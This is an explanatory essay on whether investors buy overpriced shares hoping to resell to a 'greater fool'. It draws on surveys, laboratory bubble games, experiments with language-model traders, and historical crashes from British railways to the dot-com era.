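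An extrapolator and a greater-fool buyer both expect prices to rise soon, so researchers cannot distinguish them by their short-run forecasts. Their answers about value, other investors and the longer run should differ. The last column shows how answers to Shiller's survey changed with the market's return over the previous year, based on correlations that Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan report.

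| Question, after a year of rising prices | Extrapolator | Greater-fool buyer | Shiller's respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will prices rise next month? | Yes | Yes | More optimistic (0.37) |
| Will they be higher in a year? | Yes | Not if the bubble bursts by then | Slightly less optimistic (−0.18, possibly chance) |
| Are shares overpriced? | No particular reason to think so | Yes | More likely to say yes (0.42) |
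| Are others too optimistic? | No particular reason to think so | Yes | More likely to say yes (0.59) |

Simple extrapolation explains the first row but not the last two. Schmidt-Engelbertz and Vasudevan suspect that the earlier surveys missed this because they asked about only one period, and people gave their short-run view whatever period the question named. In one of those surveys, investors' answers about the next six months correlated much more strongly with the one-month forecasts of Shiller's respondents (0.53) than with the same respondents' one-year forecasts (0.23).

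The pattern in the table could still come from two different groups of people. After a rise, extrapolators might expect further gains while sceptics say shares are overpriced, and the monthly averages would look as if the same people believed both. Only answers that show both beliefs in the same person can settle this, so the 35% who expected a drop but advised staying invested are more informative than any of the correlations.

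Gorodnichenko and Yin's questionnaire also tested this by asking people how they would change the amount they had in shares if the S&P 500 had risen by 20% in three months. The average answer was an increase of 19%, and people thought that others would increase theirs by 28%. When asked what they would do if other investors made no change, people gave an average increase of 16%, only about a sixth lower. If most of them had been counting on greater fools, the fall should have been much larger, because they would have lost most of their reason to buy.

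These answers were about an imaginary market, but they suggest that extrapolation matters more than greater-fool reasoning for most small investors. An investor can also do both, since someone who expects a trend to continue may expect other people to chase it.

Investors' stated beliefs are an imperfect guide to their behaviour. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios*, Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues (2019) compared wealthy investors' survey answers with their accounts and found that more optimistic investors held more shares, but the difference was small on average. Gorodnichenko and Yin think this is partly because most researchers measure only investors' own expectations, and so miss the opposite effect of what investors think others expect.

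### What fund managers say about AI shares

Bank of America has surveyed fund managers about their holdings and worries since 1998. In September 2025 their answers looked much like greater-fool buying. Jackson reports in *Fund managers pile into tech stocks despite record overvaluation fears* that managers had their largest overweight in global shares for seven months (they were "overweight" in that they held more than their benchmarks did), while a record number said shares were overvalued. investingLive's *BofA FMS* (2025) reports that 45% of managers that November named an AI bubble as the biggest "tail risk", an unlikely event that would do great damage. Yet managers were more overweight in shares than at any time since February.

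They stayed heavily invested for most of the following year. Jones (2026) reported that in August 2026 cash made up only 3.5% of their portfolios, and that they were more overweight in shares than at any time since November 2021.

Then they cut their exposure to technology. John's Reuters report, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* (2026), says that the net overweight in technology fell from 37% in October to 12% in November, the largest monthly drop in 20 years. The November survey covered 169 managers with $461 billion between them. These are percentages of managers, not of money, as the Chinese news site 东方财富网's *美银全球基金经理调查：科技股净超配比例现2006年以来最大降幅* (2026) points out. If 40% of managers are overweight and 28% are underweight, for example, the net figure is 12%. So even after the cut, more managers were still overweight in technology than underweight.

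EconoTimes' *Fund Managers Rank AI Bubble as Top Market Tail Risk in November Survey* (2026) reports that an AI bubble was again the most common choice of top tail risk, though the share of managers who named it, 34%, was lower than a year earlier. A manager can choose this answer without believing that there is a bubble, because the question is about what could go badly wrong. Since two-thirds of managers chose something else, those who feared a bubble and those who were overweight in technology could be entirely different people.

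The managers also reduced their cash, from 3.9% of their portfolios in October to 3.6% in November, according to *Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026). Only 3% expected a recession, and the group became less negative about bonds. They seem to have moved money from technology into other investments, plausibly because they were worried about AI spending. A record 38% said companies were investing too much, and 52% expected at least one of the largest cloud-computing companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

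Several kinds of investor could have made the same sales:

- A believer might have sold because lower spending on data centres would mean lower sales for chipmakers.
- An extrapolator might have sold because the Nasdaq had fallen by more than 5% in October.
- Someone riding a bubble might have sold because they expected others to leave soon.
- A manager who had bought technology shares to keep up with an index might have felt safer holding fewer once rivals were cutting back.

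One question in the survey is about other investors. Managers name the trade they consider most crowded, and in November 2026 the most common answer was owning semiconductor shares. This shows what managers think others own, but not whether they expect those investors to buy more or sell quickly. Bank of America could reveal more about motives by reporting how the managers who call shares overvalued are themselves invested, and by asking them what they expect other managers to do next.

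## Speculation in experimental markets, with people and with AI agents

Even if fund managers answered those questions honestly, nobody could check whether the shares they call overvalued really are. In a laboratory market, the experimenter decides what an asset will pay and tells every trader, so anyone can work out its fundamental value and measure how far the price is from it. The experimenter can also change a single rule, such as whether buyers may resell, and measure how the overpricing changes.

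### A share that loses value every period

Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams introduced the standard design in 1988. Participants start with cash and shares, which they trade with one another for a fixed number of periods. Every share pays a random dividend at the end of each period, and everyone knows the possible amounts and how likely each one is. After the last dividend, the shares are worth nothing.

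Levine and Zajac (2016), in *Institutionalization in Efficient Markets*, ran a small version of this market. Six people traded for ten periods, and a share had a 50% chance of paying 20 cents at the end of each period. The expected dividend was 10 cents, so a share was worth $1.00 at the start, 90 cents after the first dividend and 10 cents before the last. The most it could pay in total was $2.00.

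Prices in these markets typically climb above value in the early periods, stay high while value falls, and drop back towards the end. As Ouyang and Sui (2026) recount in *Dissecting AI Trading*, Smith and his colleagues found that the price tended to rise after periods with many more offers to buy than to sell, and to fall once offers to buy became scarcer. Their 1988 article also raised greater-fool buying as a possible explanation.

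That explanation fits the price path, but so does confusion about a value that keeps changing. Other researchers have since produced bubbles in shares of constant value, so a falling value can't be the only cause. *Learning in Speculative Bubbles* (Hong, Moinas and Pouget, 2018) reviews studies in which overpricing faded once the same people had repeated the market about three times. Those people may have learned what the share was worth, or that the others now knew it too and would no longer overpay, so the effect of experience doesn't settle which explanation is right. In later studies, overpricing returned when newcomers joined or when experienced traders faced new market conditions.

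The laboratory evidence on short sales is also mixed. *The Bubble Game* (Moinas and Pouget, 2012) cites an experiment in which bubbles tended to disappear once traders could sell short, as Miller's argument predicts. But Levine and Zajac list short selling among the conditions under which bubbles have persisted.

### Overpricing when nobody can resell

Vivian Lei, Charles Noussair and Charles Plott tested the greater-fool explanation directly in 2001. They used the 1988 design but stopped buyers from reselling, so buyers could only collect dividends and could not have been hoping to sell to a greater fool. According to Moinas and Pouget, some participants still paid more than the dividends were worth on average.

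They may have been confused or enjoyed the gamble. In Levine and Zajac's market, someone who likes risk might pay $1.20 at the start for a share worth $1.00 on average, because it could pay as much as $2.00. No taste for risk would justify paying $2.10 without a chance to resell. Prices in the sessions occasionally exceeded the most that the remaining dividends could pay, so those buyers were either mistaken or counting on a resale.

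Lei, Noussair and Plott's result therefore means that confusion or a love of risk explains some overpricing, but it sets no upper limit on how much speculation adds when resale is possible. It even makes speculation look more sensible, because if some people will overpay for a share they can never sell, a trader hoping to find a greater fool has a fair chance of meeting one.

### Buyers who had worked out the value

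Levine and Zajac asked whether traders understood a share's value before they began trading. They gave 62 students, spread over ten sessions, a questionnaire about the share's price before trading started. In nine of the ten sessions, the average answers fitted the true values better than the later trading prices did. The students seem to have abandoned a reasonably good valuation once they started to trade.

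This leaves much less room for confusion about value but doesn't rule it out. An average can be right even when one or two people in a group of six are badly wrong, and they may be the ones who bid the price up.

Levine and Zajac also split the gap between price and value into an error that traders shared and errors that varied by trader. The shared error made up most of the total in all but one session, and it tended to grow as trading went on. They conclude that traders quickly absorbed a shared idea of a normal price and took it for granted, even though they could communicate only through bids and offers.

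They reject the greater-fool explanation because the students showed no overconfidence and thought their own valuations were about as accurate as other people's. This is a weak test because a greater-fool buyer has to expect others to pay more, but need not think them less skilled. Six people trying to guess the same resale price will also tend to make the same errors, as the investors in Allen, Morris and Shin's model do when they all rely on one public report. Shared errors could come from speculators, extrapolators or people who accept the going price.

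### A line of buyers who don't know their place

Moinas and Pouget designed a game in which the experimenter tells everyone that the asset pays nothing, which removes almost all doubt about its value. Three traders form a line without being told their places. The first can buy at a price of 1, 10, 100 or a higher power of ten, with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Each later trader can buy at ten times the previous price. If a trader refuses, the game ends and the current owner keeps the worthless asset.

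Each trader risks only 1 unit of money. The experimenter acts as an outside investor, supplying the rest of the price and taking a proportional share of the proceeds. A trader who buys and resells turns that unit into 10, and a trader who buys and can't resell loses it.

Each trader can infer something about their place in the order from the price. Only the first trader can see a price of 1, and only the first or second can see 10. At a price of 100, the odds of being first, second or third are 1 to 2 to 4, so the chance of being last is 4/7. The odds are the same at every higher price. The last column of the table follows from the payoffs.

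| Price offered | Chance of being last | How many of the next traders must be willing to buy for a purchase to pay on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 10 | 0% | 10% |
| 100 or more, with no price cap | 57% | 23% |
| The highest possible price, with a cap | 100% | No number is enough |

Without a cap on the first price, no trader is ever certain to be last. Everyone can then buy without making a mistake, because each trader does best by buying if the others do. With a cap, nobody should buy, which traders can work out by reasoning backward from the last trader. If the first price can only be 1, a trader who sees 100 must be last and should refuse, so the traders who see 10 and 1 should refuse too. If the first price can be as high as 10,000, the last could be 1,000,000, and a trader who sees 1 needs six steps of this backward reasoning.

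People bought both with and without a price cap. With a cap, they were more likely to buy when the price was further from the maximum. Moinas and Pouget call this a snowball effect, and a few mistakes are enough to start it. If one in eight traders who see a price of 100 buys by mistake, a trader who sees 10 is right to buy, and a trader who sees 1 has even better odds.

The published version, *The Bubble Game* (Moinas and Pouget, 2013), fits several theories of imperfect reasoning to these choices. Two did well. In the first, *quantal response*, people usually choose the better option but sometimes make mistakes, and they know that others do too. It fitted better than a theory related to level-k reasoning in which people underestimate how carefully others think. In the second, people know roughly how often a broad class of traders buys but don't consider the particular price the next trader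 will face. A trader just below the cap might then overlook that the next trader is certain to be last.

Only a trader who sees the highest price is sure to lose by buying, so most of the buying in this game must come from beliefs about other traders. Doubt about others' reasoning is harder to separate from deliberate speculation, because a trader who has such doubts may be right to speculate. For example, someone who thinks that a quarter of the others would buy at the next price should buy too.

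### How often people buy, and what they learn

Hong, Moinas and Pouget had 132 students play the game ten or twenty times, with different partners in each round. When there were ten rounds and the first price could only be 1, the first trader bought in 70% of markets in the first round and 20% in the tenth. Each percentage is rough because it comes from only ten markets, but experience seemed to reduce speculation.

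It did not when the first price could be as high as 10,000. After the first round, everyone who saw a price of 1 bought. Buying at prices of 10, 100 and 1,000 seemed to become more common with practice, and even after twenty rounds all three traders often bought.

Students bought less often after they had been left with the asset, but not after they had seen the highest possible price, which makes it obvious that the chain must end. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the buyers had understood the game all along. They also cite a 2013 experiment in which people who were better at inferring intentions from other people's actions were more prone to join a bubble. If confusion caused most speculation, these people should have speculated less.

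However, the game makes speculation unusually attractive. If all three traders buy, they gain a combined 17 (9 + 9 − 1), which the experimenter pays. The traders in Tirole's hot-potato example had no outside source of money. A trader in the game is more like a fund manager gambling with clients' money than a saver risking their own. The game's buying rates therefore show that people will knowingly speculate on a worthless asset, but they don't measure how many buyers of AI shares are doing so.

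### Language models as traders

Researchers have recently repeated such experiments with large language models, the AI systems that write text in products such as ChatGPT. Each trader or forecaster is an AI agent, a copy of a model that receives the rules and recent prices and replies with its reasoning and decisions.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) found that all six language models they tested priced a share far closer to its value than people did. Each AI market had twenty copies of the same model, and the researchers ran nineteen markets with people. The share paid either 0.4 or 1 each period, with equal chances, cash earned 5% interest, and the experimenters bought back every share for 14 after thirty periods. The expected dividend of 0.7 divided by 0.05 is also 14, so the share's value never changed. Four of the models produced some overpricing or none, one overpriced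 steadily to the end, and one traded below value. Henning and colleagues warn against using language models as substitutes for human traders.

Ouyang and Sui used almost the same market with fourteen models and twenty periods. They told the agents in the instructions that the asset was worth 14, so no agent had to calculate its value. Some models traded almost exactly at 14, while others deviated from it by more than 10.

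Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, repeated a different experiment, in which six participants only forecast a price. The average forecast for the next period determines the price in this one:

price now = (average forecast of the next price + 3) ÷ 1.05

In this market, the average dividend is 3 and the interest rate is 5%, so the asset's value is 3 / 0.05 = 60. If everyone forecasts a price of 80, the price becomes 79, so the forecasts turn out nearly right. Saxena and colleagues count a price above 300 for at least three periods in a row as a bubble. Five of six human groups had produced one. Fifteen AI models were then tested, each forecasting alongside copies of itself. Five produced bubbles, three kept the price at or very near 60, and the other seven did neither.

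The table compares some of the results. A typical distance is the square root of the average squared gap between price and value.

| | Typical distance from 14, Henning and colleagues | Typical distance from 14, Ouyang and Sui | Average price when value is 60, Saxena and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 21 | – | 204 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 | – |
| GPT-4o Mini | – | 10.3 | 76 |
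| Llama 3.1 70B | – | 10.7 | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | – | 0.2 | – |
| o3-mini | – | – | 430 |
| Qwen3-14B | – | – | 255 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | – | – | 60 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o deviated from value about six times as much in Ouyang and Sui's market as in Henning and colleagues', although the dividends, interest rate and buyback price were the same. The number of periods and the instructions differed, and the model versions may have too. GPT-4o Mini was among the worst in Ouyang and Sui's market but never produced a bubble in the forecasting experiment. A model's tendency to overpay evidently varies from one market to another.

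### Why some models form bubbles

Saxena and colleagues trace bubbles to models of middling ability that forecast boldly. Weaker models tend to extend a rising price in a straight line, which is too cautious to overcome the pull of the fixed dividend. The most capable models work out that the share is worth 60. The models in between can recognise that a price is accelerating, and if they forecast that the acceleration will continue, a bubble forms.

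They tested part of this explanation on Qwen3-14B, which has a switch that makes it write out its reasoning before it answers. Bubbles formed in all twenty runs with reasoning on and in none of the forty runs with it off. When they left reasoning off but told the model to consider curves and exponential growth, bubbles formed in 52% of runs. This is good evidence that, for this model, the ability to extrapolate more elaborately causes bubbles.

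More reasoning does not always have that effect. Ouyang and Sui cite a 2026 working paper by Álvaro Cartea and colleagues in which language models played sequential bubble games. Greater reasoning effort reduced speculation but did not end it. The results may differ because a little reasoning helps a model detect a trend while more helps it detect the value, or because the two experiments set different tasks.

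Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, repeated classic herding experiments with AI agents and found that the agents relied mainly on their private information and less on market trends. Hansen and Lee suggest that AI investment advice could lead to fewer bubbles. In a different task, Ouyang and Sui's agents expected recent price rises to continue even though their instructions gave the asset's value, so an agent that doesn't copy other investors may still extrapolate.

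Some models' training data may also have included these experiments. When Saxena and colleagues showed the models the instructions, o3, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash could name the original study. That might help explain why GPT-5 Mini and Gemini-3-Flash priced so accurately, but o3's markets still formed a bubble every time. Qwen3-14B, whose results were closest to people's, showed no sign of recognising the study.

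### When a calm model joins a bubble

A model can also behave very differently when the other agents in its market run on a different model. Saxena and colleagues put one copy of Gemini-3-Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. In markets with only its own copies, Gemini-3-Flash had always forecast exactly 60. It began the same way here, but once the price moved away from 60, it started to work out what the others would forecast and followed them upwards. It earned an average of 536 points a period, compared with 388 for the Qwen agents, and the bubbles rose and burst faster than in markets with Qwen alone. GPT-5 Mini also stopped forecasting 60, but for a while it blended its old forecast with the trend. It earned 320 points and made the bubbles slower.

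The experiment isolates the higher-order belief that greater-fool buying requires. Only the other forecasters changed, while the model and the value of the share stayed the same, so the switch must have been a response to the other forecasters. These agents were not greater-fool buyers, however, because they bought nothing and earned points only for accuracy.

In a market with six different models, bubbles formed in about half of fifty runs, though only two of the six models formed them on their own. Henning and colleagues also saw a bubble in one of their three mixed markets. Developers have since replaced many of these models with more capable ones. If the pattern holds, newer models would price shares well among themselves but may still follow a bubble that others start.

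### What the agents' written reasons reveal

To look for greater-fool reasoning, Ouyang and Sui had another language model score each of their agents' written plans and notes from 0 to 1 on twenty themes. The score for recognising an overpriced share and intending to sell it to later buyers was about 0.21 higher when the price was above 14 than when it was 14 or lower. The score for following price trends was 0.18 higher, and the score for concern about when other traders would leave was about 0.05 higher. They conclude that the agents often knowingly took part in bubbles.

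What the agents wrote had some connection with how they traded. An agent whose plan leaned towards buying was about 20 percentage points more likely to be a net buyer in the next period than one whose plan was neutral. Each agent also read its earlier notes before trading again, so the notes could influence its decisions in a way that an investor's survey answers rarely do.

But some of the increase in greater-fool talk is close to automatic, because an agent can only write that a share is overpriced when it is, and Ouyang and Sui counted every price above 14 as a bubble. The agents had also learned to write from human texts, which include many accounts of people riding bubbles, so an agent could give a familiar explanation for a purchase it would have made anyway.

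Ouyang and Sui went further and changed the instructions for every agent in a market, to encourage or discourage one habit at a time. With the ordinary instructions, the average price was about 17.0. (Their text describes these results as changes in the reasoning scores, but those scores cannot exceed 1, so the figures must be prices.)

| Habit | Average price when encouraged | Average price when discouraged |
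|---|---|---|
| Riding the bubble | 22.0 | 15.4 |
| Following price trends | 22.3 | 15.4 |
| Believing in a new era | 22.5 | 14.9 |
| Projecting past returns and ignoring value | 20.2 | 14.7 |
| Worrying about when others will sell | 16.8 | 16.9 |

Instructions clearly can change the size of a bubble, but they are weaker evidence of what caused it. If an agent rides a bubble when told to, that shows only that it follows instructions. Instructions that discourage a behavior are more informative. Telling agents not to ride the bubble removed about half of the overpricing, and telling them not to project past returns removed about three-quarters. These effects add up to more than the whole, so they can't be separate shares of the cause. Discouraging belief in a new era also reduced overpricing, even though talk of a new era had been no more common in bubbles than at other times. All three of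 these instructions steered agents back towards fundamentals, which may be why they lowered the price.

The final period is a better test of motive than the written reasons, because nobody can resell after it. A share bought then pays one last dividend of at most 1 and a buyback price of 14, so paying more than 15 is a mistake, not speculation. In Henning and colleagues' experiment, the price in markets of GPT-3.5 agents rose steadily and never crashed, which suggests that those agents were confused. In markets of Grok-2 agents, the price rose and then crashed, as expected if traders were speculating on a bubble and trying to sell before it burst, though traders who expected past price trends to continue could have produced the same pattern.

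## How prices built on a technology story have fallen

An overpriced share in a laboratory market has to fall, because everyone knows when it will pay its last dividend. A company's shares have no such date, so they can stay expensive for years. When they do fall, the cause may be disappointing sales, a drop in what investors will pay for each dollar of sales, or both.

### Splitting a fall into sales and multiple

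A share's price equals the company's sales per share times the multiple of sales that investors will pay. Suppose a company has yearly sales of $1 a share and trades at 30 times sales, or $30. A few years later its sales have doubled to $2 a share, but investors will pay only 5 times sales, so the price is $10. Investors who bought at $30 have lost two-thirds of their money, even though the company grew as promised.

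At 5 times sales, the price returns to $30 only when sales reach $6 a share, six times the original figure. If sales grow 25% a year, that takes eight years from the purchase.

An investor who believes the story should expect the price-to-sales multiple to fall as the company matures, and can allow for it. To earn 10% a year for ten years while the multiple drops from 30 to 5, the investor needs sales per share to grow almost 16-fold, or 32% a year. The danger is that the multiple falls before sales have grown enough to make up for it.

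New shares and lower profit margins also affect the share price. If the company doubles its sales but issues 25% more shares, sales per share rise by only 60%. The ratio of price to sales equals the profit margin times the ratio of price to profits, so a company at 30 times sales with a 30% margin trades at 100 times profits. If competition halves the margin and investors still pay 100 times profits, the price halves even though sales have not changed.

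The split shows what changed but not why. A multiple can fall because investors who believe the story lower their growth forecasts, because those who planned to resell stop expecting to find buyers, or because interest rates rise. If the discount rate rises from 9% to 10%, a dollar due next year loses 0.9% of its present value, while a dollar due in ten years loses 8.7%.

### When insiders can sell

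People who own shares before a company lists usually agree not to sell them for a set period afterwards, most often six months. When this *lock-up* ends, the number of shares for sale can jump, and many of the new sellers know the company well.

Ofek and Richardson, in *DotCom Mania* (2003), studied 305 internet companies that listed between January 1998 and April 2000. Over roughly the four weeks around the end of the lock-up, the average share fell 8.6% relative to internet shares as a whole. About four insiders per company sold shares in the month after the lock-up ended, up from fewer than one in the month before, and selling continued at that pace for at least six months. Short sellers also found more shares to borrow. In February 2000, they had sold short 3.4% of the average company's shares if its lock-up had ended, compared with 1.5% if the lock-up was still in force.

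These lock-ups ended close together, and by the summer of 2000 insiders had become free to sell almost $300 billion of internet shares. Ofek and Richardson argue that the large number of new sellers burst the bubble. Their index of internet shares fell from 1,030 at the start of March to 430 at the end of April.

The largest figure they report is from before the crash, when shares lost about a third relative to the index in the six months after a lock-up ended. Most of this comes from comparing those months with the six months before, when the same shares were beating the index by 0.23% a day. After the lock-up, the shares roughly matched the index, which is a much milder result than losing a third.

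In *Downward Sloping Demand Curves, the Supply of Shares*, Schultz (2006) tested the argument by sorting internet companies according to whether their insiders could sell during the crash.

| Lock-up between 13 March and 17 April 2000 | Change in share price |
|---|---|
| Still in force | −61% |
| About to end, or ended in the past three months | −61% |
| Ended earlier | −54% |

Internet shares that insiders could not yet sell because of lock-ups did slightly worse in the crash than the rest. They should have held up best if insiders' sales had caused the crash company by company. Internet shares in general also did no worse in months when many lock-ups ended. Schultz attributes about 42 percentage points of the 58% average loss to the fall in the whole stock market, to which internet shares were very sensitive, and at most 13 points to lock-ups.

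Insiders' sales in one company might still have lowered other companies' share prices, since insiders sold gradually and the effect need not have appeared in the month when a lock-up ended. But the safest conclusion is that these sales can take several per cent off a company's price but can't explain why a whole industry lost more than half its value in five weeks. The effect could be larger for Anthropic, which sold a much smaller part of itself when it listed than the 18% typical of the companies Schultz studied.

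It is odd that prices fall on a date everyone knows in advance. Hong and colleagues explain this partly through higher-order beliefs. In their model, the optimists who own the shares assume that the insiders are just as optimistic and will keep their shares. When the insiders sell more than expected, the optimists learn that they were wrong about what the insiders believed.

### When the money or the silence ends

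A company that loses money has to keep raising money, and a lower share price makes this harder. Suppose a company has 10 million shares and needs $100 million. At $50 a share, it sells 2 million new shares and the old owners keep 83% of the business. At $10, it has to sell 10 million and the old owners keep half. So a fall in the price can reduce what each share is worth even if nothing has changed in the business. If investors refuse to buy at any price, the company may close. According to Schultz, internet companies raised $9.7 billion from share sales in February 2000 but sold almost no shares in 2001.

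The third trigger is public news, which can make traders' private doubts shared and lead them to sell at the same time, as in Abreu and Brunnermeier's model. On 4 December 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was behind its revenue targets for the quarter. Shares in SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a 15% gain to a 7% loss that day in Tokyo, according to the Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026).

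That report also gave most investors new information about OpenAI, so the drop doesn't show that shared doubt lowered the price. A clearer example would be a fall after news that investors already knew, such as the one that followed the analyst's downgrade of Citigroup, which mostly repeated what others had written. Such cases are rare because journalists seldom report old information as news.

### British railways in the 1840s

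Britain's first modern passenger railway opened in 1830, and by the early 1840s the established lines were earning good profits. Promoters then proposed more than a thousand new lines. An index of railway shares peaked at 1,984 on 8 August 1845 and fell 66% to a low of 673 on 19 April 1850 (Campbell and Turner, 2012, *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania*).

The railways themselves kept growing throughout. The first three columns below come from Odlyzko (2012), *The Railway Mania*, and the last is miles multiplied by revenue per mile.

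| Year | Miles open | Revenue per mile | Total revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,536 | £3,470 | £8.8 million |
| 1847 | 3,945 | £2,870 | £11.3 million |
| 1849 | 5,996 | £2,100 | £12.6 million |
| 1850 | 6,621 | £2,080 | £13.8 million |

Total revenue rose by more than half while the shares lost two-thirds of their value. The companies had raised a great deal of new capital to build the extra miles. Promoters had promised that each mile of new line would cost about £20,000 and bring in £2,000 a year. By Odlyzko's account, the lines actually cost 50% to 100% more and mostly earned between £1,000 and £1,500 a mile. So £100 of investors' money brought in £2.50 to £5 a year instead of the promised £10, before the cost of running the trains.

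For this reason, share prices fell mainly because dividends fell, and much less because the multiple did. Campbell (2010), in *Cross-Section of a 'Bubble'*, tracks the railway lines that were already running in 1843. Their dividends rose to 7.2% of paid-in capital by July 1847, then fell 60%, to 2.9%, by the end of 1850. Their share prices peaked in August 1845, almost two years before dividends did, and were still 58% below that peak at the end of 1850, when Campbell's figures end.

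Campbell concludes that there was no bubble in the economic sense. For each of 417 weeks, Campbell compared the share prices of railways with those of twenty other large companies. Railways looked overpriced in 31 to 110 of those weeks, depending on the method, when the comparison allowed for current dividends and risk, but in none when it also allowed for later changes in dividends.

This check is useful, but it assumes investors foresaw dividends that the railways had not yet paid. Some of those dividends also made the railways look more profitable than they were. Odlyzko explains that a railway could count the revenue from a half-finished branch while paying nothing to the people who had financed it, because new shares usually earned no dividend until the whole branch opened. The check also leaves out the new companies, which made the wildest promises. In *Collective hallucinations and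 inefficient markets* (2010), Odlyzko argues that investors could have seen from reliable figures at the time that there would not be enough demand for the railways.

The way people paid for new shares made the losses worse. A subscriber put down a 10% deposit and owed the rest in instalments whenever the company asked. With £2 down on a £20 share, a rise of £1 was a 50% profit, but a fall of £2 wiped out the deposit, and the subscriber still owed the other £18. *Railway Mania*, an online history, attributes the boom mainly to investors' short-sighted hope that recent profits would last, and says the instalments made it worse. One would expect believers or extrapolators to have that hope.

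There is little direct evidence of greater-fool buying. Contemporaries complained about "stags", who applied for new shares under false addresses, but when a parliamentary committee checked the 1,101 subscribers to one railway, it found only four fictitious ones. Campbell and Turner show that merchants supplied 31% of the capital pledged to new lines, while women and clergymen, who were thought to be naive investors, supplied 1.2%. For the peak year, their list covers only people who pledged at least £2,000, so it misses smaller investors. Experienced people clearly took part on a large scale, but the lists don't record whether they thought the shares were worth the price.

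### Radio shares around 1929

Radio was the new technology of the 1920s, and Radio Corporation of America (RCA) was its leading stock. Time magazine reported in 1937 that an RCA share rose from $2.50 in 1922 to as much as $549 in 1929, before the company split each share into five. According to Taylor's *RCA and the Roaring Twenties*, the stock fell 98% from its post-split peak of $114.75 to $2.625 in May 1932.

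A lower multiple can't account for all of the 98% fall. InternetNews' *More Lessons Of History* puts the peak price at 72 times profits, though other accounts say about 42. Even starting from 72, the fall would have left the shares at less than twice their 1929 profits, which makes sense only if investors thought those profits were gone. Time's *No Radio Report* says manufacturers had produced too many radios by the end of 1929, and the Great Depression followed. RCA earned $1.95 million in the three months to September 1937, compared with $10.1 million in the last three months of 1928. Christmas always made the last quarter the strongest, but the gap is still large for a company whose product had by then reached most American homes.

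The rest of the stock market also fell in the Depression. The Dow Jones average lost almost 90% between 1929 and 1932, so RCA's shareholders ended up with about a fifth of what they would have had in the wider market. According to InternetNews, RCA's shares did not return to their 1929 price until 1966. When General Electric bought the company in 1986, it paid $66 a share, or $198 for each 1929 share after adjusting for a later three-for-one split. Someone who had bought at the 1929 peak would have made about 1% a year over 57 years, not counting dividends.

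RCA is better evidence of buying to resell than the railways are. Time's *Stock Trading Fury* describes how, during the boom, the broker Michael Meehan bought and sold RCA shares for a group of wealthy traders. They knew that others had sold short, bought more shares than the short sellers could supply, and "managed a sort of corner". In a corner, short sellers who have to return borrowed shares can buy them only from the group, at its price. RCA's share price rose by $30.

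These traders were evidently relying on other people's positions, and the future of radio hardly mattered to them. But a trapped short seller is not quite a greater fool, because he is forced to buy. Time also doesn't report what Meehan's clients thought RCA was worth, and what the many people who bought at the top thought is also unknown.

### The Nifty Fifty, a case for the defence

Around 1972, American institutional investors favoured about fifty large, fast-growing companies, including Coca-Cola, Disney and McDonald's. At the end of 1972, shares in these "Nifty Fifty" traded at an average of 42 times profits, compared with 19 for the S&P 500. By late 1974 the shares had fallen more than 40%, according to See It Market's *Are The Magnificent Seven In A Bubble?* For years investors cited them as a standard example of overpricing.

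Jeremy Siegel, a finance professor at the Wharton School, calculated the returns for investors who held on. From December 1972 to August 1998, the fifty shares returned 12.2% a year and the S&P 500 returned 12.7%, a gap of half a percentage point according to the Los Angeles Business Journal. An investor who put $1,000 into the fifty at the worst possible time would have had about $19,200, compared with $21,500 from the index.

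Faster profit growth nearly made up for the shares' higher price. Real Investment Advice's *Are the Magnificent Seven in a Bubble?* notes that the companies' profits grew about 3 percentage points a year faster than the market's. Over almost 26 years, that made their profits 2.1 times what they would have been at the market's growth rate, while the shares had cost 2.2 times as much as the market for each dollar of profit. In Wharton Magazine's *Do Growth Stocks Ultimately Justify Their Price?*, Siegel tells investors not to fear large growth companies priced at 30 or more times profits.

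Several objections limit Siegel's lesson without overturning it. Returns varied widely around the average, and the most expensive of the fifty stocks did poorly over the long run. Polaroid, one of the most expensive, went bankrupt in 2001. The calculation also stops in 1998, during another boom in large growth shares, when investors were again paying high multiples for the survivors. Few people can wait 26 years. The 1973–74 fall was not limited to these companies, though, since the S&P 500 lost almost half its value too.

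Siegel's companies were also already highly profitable. A price of 42 times profits depends far less on future results than Palantir's 53 times *sales*, so his result can't be applied to the most expensive AI shares. But it does show that a steep fall is weak evidence that the earlier price was foolish.

This case also shows the least sign of greater-fool buying. Fund managers called these "one decision" shares, which an investor would buy and never sell. Some may have said so while planning to sell, but the slogan describes an investor who believes the shares are worth keeping.

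### Internet shares, 1998–2002

Internet shares returned more than 1,000% in the two years to February 2000, and Ofek and Richardson found that the whole gain had disappeared by the end of that year. The Nasdaq Composite, which covers nearly all the shares on the exchange, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. It did not pass its old high until 2015.

A share price can fall because sales fall, because investors pay a lower multiple of sales, or both, and the mix differed between two of the survivors. The table combines their closing prices with the sales in their annual reports. Amazon's prices are not adjusted for its 2022 share split.

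| | Cisco | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Highest close | $80.06 (March 2000) | $106.69 (December 1999) |
| Lowest close | $8.60 (October 2002) | $5.97 (September 2001) |
| Fall | 89% | 94% |
| Yearly sales near the peak | $18.9 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Yearly sales near the low | $18.9 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Multiple of sales | 30, then 3 | 22, then 0.7 |
| Price back above the old high | December 2025 | October 2009 |

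Cisco's sales were the same when its shares hit their low as when they peaked, so almost the entire loss came from a lower price-to-sales multiple. Amazon's shares fell even further, although its sales nearly doubled. The general story was right in both cases, since people did shop online and needed vast amounts of network equipment to do it.

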